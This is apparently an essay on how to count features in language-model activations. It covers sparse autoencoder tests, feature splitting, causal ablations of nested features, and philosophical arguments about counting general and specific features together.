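The second row describes how much space the representation takes up, so it is compatible with either of the others. The first and third differ on what happens when an input mentions two months. If each month is a unit vector in the plane, January and March add up to a vector of length 1.73 that points at February. Its inner product is 1.73 with February and 1.5 with each of the other two, so the strongest reading is for a month the input didn't mention. January and July cancel completely. A network with only this plane could not keep track of two arbitrary months. If a model can reliably do so at a single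 token, it must have more than the plane, which strengthens the case for twelve features.

The mistake about February would often be harmless in the artificial data, where a text with January and March usually has February too. This is one reason correlated features can share a plane more easily than unrelated ones.

General features add one more dimension. Engels and colleagues found that the direction of greatest variation within a group usually measured intensity and was not part of the circle, so the whole structure resembled a cone. If that direction is present for every month, it corresponds to p in the animal example, with "month" as the parent and the positions on the circle as the offsets of its children. A list with "month" and the twelve named months would then have thirteen entries in three dimensions.

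Merging similar entries doesn't give a stable count either. If the parent and the offsets have equal length, neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.93. Suppose we link latents with a cosine above 0.9 and count each linked group once. January is then linked to February, February to March and so on around the year, for a total of one. Raising the threshold to 0.95 breaks every link and gives a total of twelve.

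## Whether the network uses the features a dictionary lists

The cosine between two directions does not show what the network does with either of them. To decide whether "animal" belongs on a list alongside "dog", researchers need to know what activates each entry and how it affects the network's behaviour. They usually start with the entry's label.

### Readable labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how often the top examples for an arbitrary direction share a theme. They used the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and about 625,000 sentences from four text collections. For each neuron or random direction, they took the ten sentences with the highest values. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten, without knowing whether it contained top examples or sentences drawn at random.

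Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of the 33 sets for random directions (82%) and 4 of the 29 random draws (14%), so a readable theme did not distinguish a neuron from a random direction. The themes also changed with the text. In questions from the website Quora, one neuron's top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia they began with dates, and in novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

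Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT can seem meaningful, partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction often come from the same cluster. They saw clusters at several scales, so a random direction that ends in a broad cluster might get the label "sport", and one that ends in a narrow cluster might get "football results". A list with readable labels at several levels of generality could therefore reflect how the text is grouped, even if the network doesn't use any of the listed directions.

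SAE labels often have to pass a stricter test, in which a language model uses the label to predict whether the latent fires on new text. The test includes text on which the latent stays off, so it can expose a label that is too broad. But Joshi and colleagues class the result as evidence of association only. It shows when a latent is active, not whether its activity matters to the network.

### Dictionaries with random directions

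Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether the usual tests can tell a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They trained three kinds of control:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the latents keep their random directions while the encoder learns when each should fire.
- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and decoder direction.
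- With a *nearly frozen decoder*, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the editing test, the researchers trained a selector to choose which latent values to copy from one city to another. The aim was to change one fact about the second city without changing others.

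| Test | Trained | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy of a probe on five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On the label test, the nearly frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs, but no single control matched the trained SAE on every test. They compare the trained SAE with whichever control did best on each test. The frozen decoder came closest on one-latent probing, and the nearly frozen decoder came closest on editing.

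Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than a control in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Because each condition had only three training runs, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that trained and random dictionaries perform equally well.

The nearly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training has a lot of room to align a latent with a useful direction. Raising the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31, gave an editing score of 0.68. Freezing the same random directions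 completely lowered the score to 0.56, so learned directions do seem to matter for editing.

The label result is harder to dismiss because the descriptions were almost as accurate for nearly frozen directions as for trained ones. A good label may reflect what the encoder learned about the text but give little information about the direction the latent adds to the activation.

In a separate test, the researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features of varying frequency, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. Three of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

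### Six levels of claim

"The network has an animal feature" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. The table below applies them to "animal".

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation carries information about whether the text mentions an animal | Some classifier does better with the activation than without it |
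| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of reader, such as a linear probe, can recover how strongly "animal" is present | The reader's error stays below a chosen limit |
| 3. Identification | The researcher has found the network's own direction for "animal", apart from its sign and scale | The data and assumptions rule out other directions |
| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction that includes "animal" can replace the activation | The network behaves as before after the replacement |
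| 5. Causal deployment | The network uses "animal" to predict words such as "breathes" | Changing the direction changes the prediction through the proposed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation of how the network uses "animal" is correct | It predicts the effects of changes that played no part in building it, such as edits to a species the researcher left out |

At the first level, evidence for a specific feature is also evidence for the general features that include it. A classifier that can detect dogs can also detect animals better than chance, because every dog is an animal. By the same reasoning, it can detect "dog or car" better than chance, so evidence at this level can't show which properties the network treats as units.

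Meeting one level doesn't guarantee meeting the levels below it. For example, when the data contained only dogs and cats, "animal" was easy to read, but two different parent directions fitted the activations equally well, so the feature was accessible but not identified. A later layer may also use a feature without recovering its value accurately enough to meet the second level.

A failed probe is also limited evidence that a feature is missing, because a different kind of probe might recover it. Suppose a network stores two independent features in a single number, adding 1 when the first is present and subtracting 1 when the second is. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear probe can explain at most half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A probe with a ReLU makes errors only when both features are present, so it explains about 95% of the variance if each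 feature occurs on 5% of inputs. A researcher who tried only linear probes could wrongly conclude that the network represented neither feature well.

The fourth level usually concerns a whole dictionary, so evidence for it doesn't show that the network needed "animal" or any other single entry.

### Counting by variance and by effect

A standard SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so it devotes latents to whatever varies most, whether or not that variation affects the network's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) introduces the *end-to-end* SAE, which is trained to preserve the network's next-token probabilities when its reconstruction replaces the original activations. A second version is also trained to preserve the activations in later layers.

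At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the second version kept the model's predictions slightly closer to the original than a standard SAE did, with about 15,000 live latents instead of 26,000. It also needed about half as many active latents per token. This suggests that much of the standard dictionary describes variation that has little effect on the predictions.

The most striking difference was at layer 10. Braun and colleagues mapped the latent directions of both dictionaries in two dimensions and found a region with 593 latents from the standard SAE and two from the second end-to-end version. These latents had no obvious common meaning, but they pointed partly away from the direction of greatest variance in the activations. That direction is almost exactly the same as the direction of some very large activations at the first token of a text.

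To measure the effect of that direction, the researchers replaced each activation's component along it with the component from another text, at every token after the first. They then compared the model's output probabilities before and after the change using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence averaged only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions. The exact value along this direction therefore has little effect on the output on average, though a divergence of 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest would give the same average.

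The 593 latents partly share that direction but aren't copies of it, and some have readable meanings of their own. The number also depends on where the researchers drew the region. The result is good evidence that the training target can greatly change a dictionary, but it doesn't show that all 593 latents are useless.

Other regions of the layer 6 map looked more like feature splitting. In one, every end-to-end latent fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts, while the standard SAE had separate latents for phrases such as "led by" and "posted by". In another, the standard SAE had 67 latents that helped predict words such as "However" and "Finally", and the end-to-end SAE had three. But training on effects doesn't always produce fewer latents. For tokens that mark the start of a new document and for some line breaks, the end-to-end SAE had 48 latents and the standard one had two.

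End-to-end training has its own weakness. The version trained only on the model's output learned very different latents when the random seed changed, and its reconstructions led to quite different activations in later layers. It preserved the output, which is the fourth level of claim, but may have done so through a different computation.

Very large activations can also distort a count of features based on their effects. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report models in which up to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. Each SAE run rebuilt that direction from a different set of latents, and those latents dominated the rankings of importance. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Their importance comes from the direction they jointly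 rebuild, so the ranking is a poor guide to which latents are separate features.

When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. They also found a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction. If that direction holds 99.9% of the variance, missing a third of the rest lowers the total explained variance by only about 0.03 percentage points.

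### Matching latents that never fire

A latent can point along a feature's direction and still play no part when the feature is present. Bal (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026) compressed 32 artificial features into eight dimensions, and 22 of them survived. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the result. A common test counts a feature as recovered if one of the SAE's decoder directions has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature's direction. Bal removed each latent that matched a feature to see whether the output changed.

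In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching latents were *inert*, meaning they never fired when their feature was present. In a well-trained one, two of the 22 were inert. Some inert latents matched their feature almost perfectly, with cosine similarities up to 0.9998.

One cause is superposition. If a network stores two features as opposite directions, w and −w, a latent that reads w has an inner product of −1 with the second feature. The ReLU turns this into zero, so the latent never fires for the second feature, and removing the latent when that feature is present has no effect. But the latent's decoder direction lies on the same line as the second feature, so adding a negative multiple of it to the activation would switch that feature on. Bal found five such pairs, in which a latent was useless for detecting a feature but effective for steering it.

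This type of inertness comes partly from ignoring the sign of the cosine, since a signed test would not have matched w with −w. Even so, we can't tell from a latent's decoder direction when it fires, and feature absorption is another example of this. Bal's test on GPT-2 small found too few matches to give a useful estimate of how often matching latents are inert. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven was inert, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%.

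### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to look for representations by their effects instead of their variance. Its *Jacobian lens* is named after the matrix that records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The lens averages the effects of a model's activations on its later outputs across many contexts to find concepts that the model is ready to express (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). The representations it finds form the *J-space*, which the researchers compare to the global workspace in theories of consciousness, a small part of the brain's activity that is available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

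According to a summary by Apolo, the J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variance in the activations. If so, it is the reverse of the layer 10 case in GPT-2, because a small part of the variance has an important role. Describing that part accurately would do little to reduce the error of an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations.

This result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects representations by their effect on the words the model produces. The lens may also miss features that the model uses but doesn't express in words. It also wouldn't easily settle how many features the network uses for a spaniel, since the model might be about to produce any of the words "animal", "dog" and "spaniel".

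Independent evidence so far is limited. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful check of the method but far from a full replication. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents responses from invited experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Such commentary can help interpret a result, but it can't replace a replication.

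### Removing the parent or the child's offset

Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic requires seeing one change while the other stays the same. This is difficult for nested features such as "dog" and "animal", because text never contains a dog that isn't an animal. An experimenter can create that case by editing the activation so that the dog feature is present without the animal feature.

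In the toy network, a dog is p + a and a cat is p + b. Suppose the model predicts "breathes" after any animal and "barks" only after a dog. Later layers could do this in at least two ways:

- *Shared feature.* One neuron reads p and favours "breathes". Another reads a and favours "barks".
- *Separate detectors.* One neuron reads the whole dog direction, (p + a)/√2, and fires only above 0.71, so it stays off for cats. It favours both "breathes" and "barks". Other neurons do the same for other species.

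The two cases have identical activations and differ only in what the next layer does, so no dictionary trained on this layer could distinguish them, however wide it was. Removing p or a from a dog's activation would give different results in the two cases.

| Removed from the dog's activation | Predictions that remain with a shared feature | Predictions that remain with separate detectors |
|---|---|---|
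| Nothing | "breathes" and "barks" | "breathes" and "barks" |
| Shared component, p | "barks" | Neither |
| Dog's offset, a | "breathes" | Neither, unless another detector responds to animals of no stated species |

The row for *p* is more informative. Removing *a* turns the dog into an animal of no stated species, which a network with separate detectors may recognise through a neuron for that case. Removing *p* leaves *a* on its own, which never happens naturally, so it could cause some general damage, but that damage should affect both predictions. If "breathes" disappears and "barks" survives, and the same happens for other species, a shared animal feature is the best explanation.

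The second arrangement depends on the threshold. If the detectors had no threshold and the next layer added them, the sum for ten species would point along 10p plus the ten offsets. That direction has a cosine of 0.95 with p, so the network would in effect be reading the shared component.

The experimenter first has to estimate p, for example by averaging the activations for several species and subtracting the average for text without animals. The estimate still contains part of each species' offset. If the offsets are as long as p and perpendicular to it and to each other, the estimate has a cosine of 0.82 with p for two species and 0.98 for 20. The average should not include dogs, so that removing the estimate from the activation for dogs leaves their own offset intact.

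The edit should also act on directions rather than latents, because absorption may have moved p into the latent for dogs. The "starts with S" ablation partly followed this design by comparing removing the whole "short" latent with removing only what was specific to that word.

The edit needs good controls. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares each latent with others that fire equally often, and counts it as causal only if its effect is larger than theirs and specific to the concept. The corresponding control here would remove an equally large component along other directions. The test also needs many different sentences, because the effect of steering can vary between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of the one intended, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes.

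A negative result would be harder to interpret. Since every dog is an animal, a later layer could recompute "animal" from *a* alone, and the model would still predict "breathes". Removing *p* from the later layers as well would help rule this out.

### Grouping latents in circuit graphs

Researchers who trace a computation through a network often draw a graph of the latents that contribute to an answer and the connections between them. These graphs quickly become too large to read. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), only latents whose activity differs between two versions of a prompt can receive a score. Gemma-2-2B had about 10,700 to 31,100 such latents per example, and keeping only the top 1% would still leave between 107 and 311.

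Splitting makes the problem worse because it divides one effect among many latents. Suppose the shared animal direction changes an answer's score by 1.0, and the dictionary spreads this over 20 latents that contribute 0.05 each. A researcher who keeps only latents with an effect above 0.1 would drop all 20 but keep an unrelated latent with an effect of 0.2. The graph would then omit "animal", although its effect was five times that of the latent that remained. For this reason, researchers often group related latents by hand and treat each group as a single part of the computation.

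Grouping latents makes a graph easier to read, but the researcher then decides how many features it contains. One person might group a latent for spaniels with other dogs, and another might group it with pets. A group is more convincing if the researcher defines it on one set of prompts and tests it on another. The test is to remove all its members together and compare the effect with that of removing other groups of the same size. Testing members one at a time isn't enough, because either of two latents may be sufficient for an answer, in which case removing only one won't change it.

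Even a well-chosen group covers only what the dictionary has captured. On the prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. The method holds this remainder fixed to keep the model's output the same, so any part of "animal" in the remainder never appears in the graph.

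## Whether counting at every level inflates claims about a network

Researchers can test whether a network uses "animal" without knowing how many other features it has. A total is a further claim. If a list includes "animal", "dog" and "spaniel", its length may exaggerate what the network represents. The argument has three premises:

1. Current methods return general and specific directions for the same inputs.
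2. The specific features often fix the value of the general one.
3. A total of represented features claims that many separate items.

A total that adds up several levels would then claim more than the evidence shows.

Counting features at every level can lead readers to greatly overestimate how many cases a network has to tell apart, if they assume the features are independent. Suppose a list has "animal" and 20 species, and no input mentions more than one species. If all 21 items could be present or absent independently, there would be 2²¹ combinations, or about two million. The inputs contain only 22: no animal, an animal of no stated species, and one combination for each named species.

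### What "animal" adds to a list of species

The first premise is true of many lists. A researcher can train one probe for animals and another for dogs, or pool SAEs of different widths, and Matryoshka SAEs are designed to encourage both general and specific latents. A standard SAE with full absorption is an exception. Its "animal" latent fires only when no species latent does, so adding up the latents doesn't count any animal twice, although someone reading only the labels might think it does.

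The second premise is a matter of degree. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal, and the species on the list cover 90% of those inputs. Whether an input mentions an animal carries 0.72 bits of information, but only 0.14 bits for someone who already knows the values of all the species features. Those 0.14 bits come from the 2% of inputs that mention an animal not on the list, and they would fall to zero if the list covered every animal mentioned.

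Complete coverage is less likely for representations than for the things they represent. Every real animal belongs to some species, but a sentence can mention an animal without specifying its species, as in the earlier example of the vet. Philosophers have noticed that someone can similarly picture a speckled hen without picturing a definite number of speckles.

### Red, scarlet and two pigeons

Even when the specific features determine the general one, the two can be different features. Johnson (1921), in *The Determinable*, called colour a *determinable* and red one of its *determinates*. Red is in turn a determinable for scarlet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* explains that anything scarlet must be red, but a red thing might be burgundy instead. Knowing that a patch is scarlet is therefore enough to know that it is red, but red and scarlet are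 different properties. Johnson thought that a determinable such as colour has a "distinctly positive content" and is more than a lack of detail.

Sophie and Alice are imaginary pigeons. Sophie pecks at anything red, while Alice pecks only at scarlet things. Both peck at a scarlet patch, but only Sophie pecks at a burgundy one. Red is the better explanation of Sophie's behaviour because the exact shade makes no difference to her. A neuron that makes "breathes" more likely after any animal resembles Sophie, and one that makes "barks" more likely only after a dog resembles Alice. If a network has a neuron like Sophie, "animal" belongs in an explanation of what the network does, even on inputs where "dog" already implies "animal".

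Some philosophers think this counts too many causes. Gillett and Rives, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call it "ontologically profligate" to credit both properties with causal powers when the determinate alone would apparently suffice. The usual reply is that determinables and determinates don't compete as causes, so a scarlet patch can move Sophie by being red without there being a second cause.

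Both sides have a point about networks, because a general feature can be real and useful without adding to the specific feature's effect. In the toy network where a dog is p + a, a later neuron that reads p receives an input of 1 from a dog, all of it from the component p. A researcher can attribute this input to "dog" or to "animal", but attributing 1 to each would give 2, twice what the neuron received.

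The relation between animal and dog fits the older model of genus and species better than that of colour and red. In a genus and species relation, the specific property consists of the general one plus something that sets it apart. Adding a to p in the toy network gives a dog, but nobody can say what to add to colour to get red. Leibniz observed that such a combination doesn't determine which part is the genus, and the sum p + a doesn't either. The parent is p because, in the data, p sometimes occurs without a, but a never occurs without p.

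The months on a circle are more like colours. Johnson pointed out that determinates differ by degrees, as red differs more from yellow than from orange. Similarly, January lies further from July than from February on the circle. Subtracting p from a dog's activation leaves a, which still marks it as a dog. But if the plane for the time of year holds everything that distinguishes the months, removing it from the activation for January leaves nothing that marks it as January.

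The inflation argument therefore applies more clearly to a list with "time of year" and all twelve months than to one with "animal" and what sets dogs apart. The second list has a general entry and a specific one, but neither contains the other. Of the four counts given earlier for the network with dogs and cats (one, two, three and five), only the count of five includes vectors that are sums of other entries.

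### Packs and cards

The third premise assumes that everyone understands a total in the same way. The logician Gottlob Frege gave a reason to doubt this, using an example that *Frege Numbers and the Relativity Argument* (Menzel, 1988) discusses. The number of a pile of two 52-card packs is two for someone counting packs and 104 for someone counting cards. Frege remarked that a person who didn't know what a complete pack was would probably arrive at any other number before two. He held that a number belongs to a concept, such as "pack in this pile", and not to the pile itself.

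Menzel adds that we could get almost any number by dividing the cards into halves, and some of the halves into smaller parts. But a set has definite members, so every description of it gives the same number.

An SAE's dictionary is a set of vectors, so "34 million latents" is a definite number. But a layer's activations have no definite number of features until someone says what counts as one feature.

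This weakens the third premise. "Two packs" and "104 cards" are both correct, and a researcher who reports 20 species features isn't denying that the network also has a general one. But totals from different levels overlap, which limits how they can be combined. It is legitimate to count 106 things that are either a pack or a card, but they are not 106 separate objects. Similarly, a list with "animal" and 20 species has 21 entries, and this total is misleading unless the researcher explains that the entries overlap. A simple rule is to name the level with every total and never add totals from different levels.

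Naming the level is hard. The philosopher John Searle wanted a rule that would put red and yellow on one level and scarlet on a lower one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that two determinates of the same determinable are on the same level if neither is a more specific version of the other. But neither scarlet nor yellow is a more specific version of the other, so the rule puts them on the same level too.

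A list with "spaniel", "poodle" and "cat" would also pass. Suppose there are two breeds of dog and two of cat. Five different lists then cover every animal exactly once:

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Animal | 1 |
| Dog, cat | 2 |
| Spaniel, poodle, cat | 3 |
| Dog, Siamese, Persian | 3 |
| Spaniel, poodle, Siamese, Persian | 4 |

SAE dictionaries probably mix levels in this way. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had fine-grained latents for San Francisco but apparently none for many London boroughs, so a dictionary's width doesn't identify a level. Naming the dictionary used, or the categories searched for, may be more accurate than naming a level.

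### How much the extra levels add

In a simple hierarchy, counting every level gives a total less than twice the count at the lowest level. Suppose 100 species belong to a tree in which every category has at least two subcategories or species directly below it. If we build the tree from the bottom, each new category merges at least two groups into one, which reduces the number of separate groups by at least one. Getting from 100 groups to a single group therefore takes at most 99 categories, for a total of at most 199 entries. If each category has ten members directly below it, there are only 11 categories, and the total is 111.

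Dividing the species further can increase the count much more. With 50 breeds for each species, the most specific level alone would have 5,000 entries.

Counting combinations inflates the total even more. Suppose inputs vary in five independent respects, such as colour and shape, with ten possible values for each. A list of single values has 50 entries, and a list of complete combinations has 100,000. Including the single values and every partial combination raises the total to 161,050. Most of the increase comes from treating combinations as units, which multiplies the count by 2,000, while adding the other levels multiplies it by about 1.6.

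The inflation argument is therefore correct about sums over levels, but summing is only part of the problem. A researcher who counted only the most specific entries could still report 100,000 features when 50 would be enough.

### Counting only the finest or broadest features

Some philosophers would favor counting only the finest level. David Armstrong held at some points in his career that all universals (properties that many things can share) are fully determinate. On this view, red is just a way of grouping particular shades.

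This rule leaves out how a network generalises. Suppose a network has learned that 20 species breathe and is then given a new one whose activation also contains the shared component p. The network will predict "breathes" straight away if a later neuron reads p, but it may not if it has a separate detector for each species. A list of the 20 species would describe both kinds of network identically, although they behave differently.

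Splitting features into finer ones also has no natural stopping point, since a wide enough dictionary can have one latent for every input. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, compares such a catalogue to Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, who has a perfect memory but can't think abstractly. Funes gives every number its own name and can't understand that this is the opposite of a number system. The comparison is fair for catalogues that record only when each latent fires. A catalogue that also recorded what each latent does could show that many of them have the same effect.

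Counting only the broadest features instead leaves out distinctions that the network uses. For example, reporting the days of the week as one feature omits the differences between days, but moving Mistral's activation from Monday's position to Thursday's changes its answer. Broad features also have no natural stopping point. Above "animal" come "living thing" and "thing", and eventually a property that every input has. Such a property never varies, so subtracting the mean activation removes it.

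### One true list or several

If a network had one correct list of features, that list would determine which levels to count. It might include "animal" and what distinguishes dogs from other animals, but not "dog" as a whole. The total would then be a fact about the network, however many levels the list covered.

Many researchers have hoped for such a list. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* quotes Bereska and Gavves on the search for "the true, disentangled features", and a review by Sharkey and colleagues on "carving neural networks at their joints". The best theoretical support is a uniqueness result by Peng and colleagues, but among other things, it requires features to occur in every combination, which nested features don't.

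The failures of SAEs don't refute this hope, since a correct list could exist even if SAEs can't find it. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist and suggest looking for them with other methods. They advise researchers to try SAEs of several widths and keep the one that works best for their task, such as probing or steering. This is sensible advice, though Leask and colleagues' methods don't predict which width will suit a given task. Following it also means no longer treating the total number of features as a fact about the network. If a narrow dictionary is best for detecting French and a wide one is best for detecting French legal terms, neither width is the number of features the network has.

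*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* goes further and questions whether there must be one correct list of features. Biologists explain how an organ works through its cells, and how cells work through molecules. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step, while another explains the firing itself through ion channels. No level is the only truly mechanistic one. On this view, feature splitting looks like a defect only if one assumes a single true decomposition. The paper proposes judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

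This argument justifies using several lists, but not adding their counts together. A biologist can count the organs in a body or its cells, but adding the two numbers would be useless. The argument also doesn't make every list acceptable. An "animal" entry still has to pass a test, such as the edit that removes p from a dog's activation, and a network with separate detectors would fail that test.

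Joshi and colleagues offer a way for the count to depend on tests without being arbitrary. They say evidence can narrow the possible explanations to a group that the available tests can't tell apart, but that this doesn't establish which entities exist. In their example, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. The toy network with a shared animal feature and the one with separate detectors are a similar case, since only someone who edited their activations could justify giving them different counts.

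Smith questions whether a list of features could ever be complete. He separates a weak hypothesis, that networks represent many things as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything this way. If each direction also has one meaning that people can understand, the strong hypothesis implies that a long enough list of features would fully describe the network. Smith thinks that the evidence supports the weak hypothesis and that the strong one is probably false. He also asks whether "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple concepts, and doubts that the world divides naturally into such concepts.

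The main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can represent something *tacitly*, through what it is disposed to do, without any internal item that stands for it. For example, a chess program may prefer one move to another because a search through many possible continuations favoured it, yet the program may not store that reason anywhere. Smith doesn't expect to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, so the example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible.

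Tacit knowledge would undermine a common reason for thinking that many features remain undiscovered. Claude could name London boroughs for which researchers had found no latent. This shows that the dictionary was missing features only if each piece of knowledge has its own direction. If some of it is tacit, a larger dictionary might still lack latents for those boroughs, or might contain latents for combinations that the network doesn't use as units.

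Adding up the features at every level overstates some parts of what a network represents, but counts can also be too low if researchers search only for properties of the input. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. A network could have a direction for something similar, but it would not correspond to any property of the input, so researchers who label latents by the text that activates them might not recognise it.

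The strong hypothesis is difficult to test. One reader commented that current methods can't distinguish a network that violates it from one whose features people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the model of separate directions would count against the hypothesis, and cited the circular features that Engels and colleagues found. These features are good evidence against a version limited to single directions, though allowing features with several dimensions could save the hypothesis. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", and that the strong view had become much less widespread.

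### Which claims depend on the total

Many claims about features don't depend on a total, so the inflation argument doesn't affect them. Others change as soon as someone counts differently.

| Claim | Published example | Effect of adding another level to the list |
|---|---|---|
| A feature exists | A plane in Mistral represents the day of the week | None |
| No feature of some kind exists | A proposal to check every feature for safety | None, unless the new level includes a feature of that kind |
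| Researchers have found a certain share of all features | The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet are probably orders of magnitude short | Changes the share |
| One network has more features than another | Dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half | Can reverse the order |
| A layer has a certain number of features per dimension | Limits on how many features a layer can store | Changes the ratio |

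A claim that a feature exists needs evidence only about that feature. Researchers should still say which of the six levels of claim they mean, because the network may not use a property that a probe can read.

A claim that a network lacks something depends on whether the search was complete, however many features it found. Smith traces the idea of checking all of a network's features for safety to "Toy Models of Superposition" and the essay *Interpretability Dreams*. Finding a million harmless features wouldn't show that a network is safe if the search had missed a dangerous one. The danger might also come from a combination of individually harmless features, or from tacit behaviour that no feature represents. Smith therefore thinks that searching for features is useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but can't guarantee that there is none.

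Shares are especially sensitive to which levels are counted, because they need a total for the whole network. In the example of coloured shapes, suppose a dictionary has a latent for each of the three colours and three shapes, but none for the nine combinations. If we count both levels together, it contains six out of 15 features, or 40%. The finding that a dictionary covered about 60% of London's boroughs avoids this problem, because the list of boroughs is fixed in advance and all its entries are of the same kind. The claim "orders of magnitude short of all the features" is not based on such a list.

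Researchers can compare networks despite some uncertainty about the unit of counting, provided that they measure both networks in the same way. The dropout result meets this condition, but it may not hold for other measures. Suppose one network distinguishes ten classes of animal with two species in each, and another distinguishes four classes with eight species in each. The first has more features for classes (ten to four), but the second has more for species (32 to 20) and more in total (36 to 30). Saying only that the second network has "more features" would leave out that it recognises fewer classes.

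Counts per dimension vary even more. The dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained on a single layer had from one to 256 latents per dimension. The limits in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* apply to a layer's capacity, so we can't infer from them how many features a trained layer contains.

Counting at several levels can also lead someone to misapply such limits. In some results, the required dimension grows with the square of the number of features active at once. If they counted every active feature as three, with "spaniel" counted as "animal", "dog" and "spaniel", they would calculate that storing the same sentences takes about nine times as many dimensions. The extra dimensions would allow for combinations that never occur, such as a spaniel that isn't a dog.
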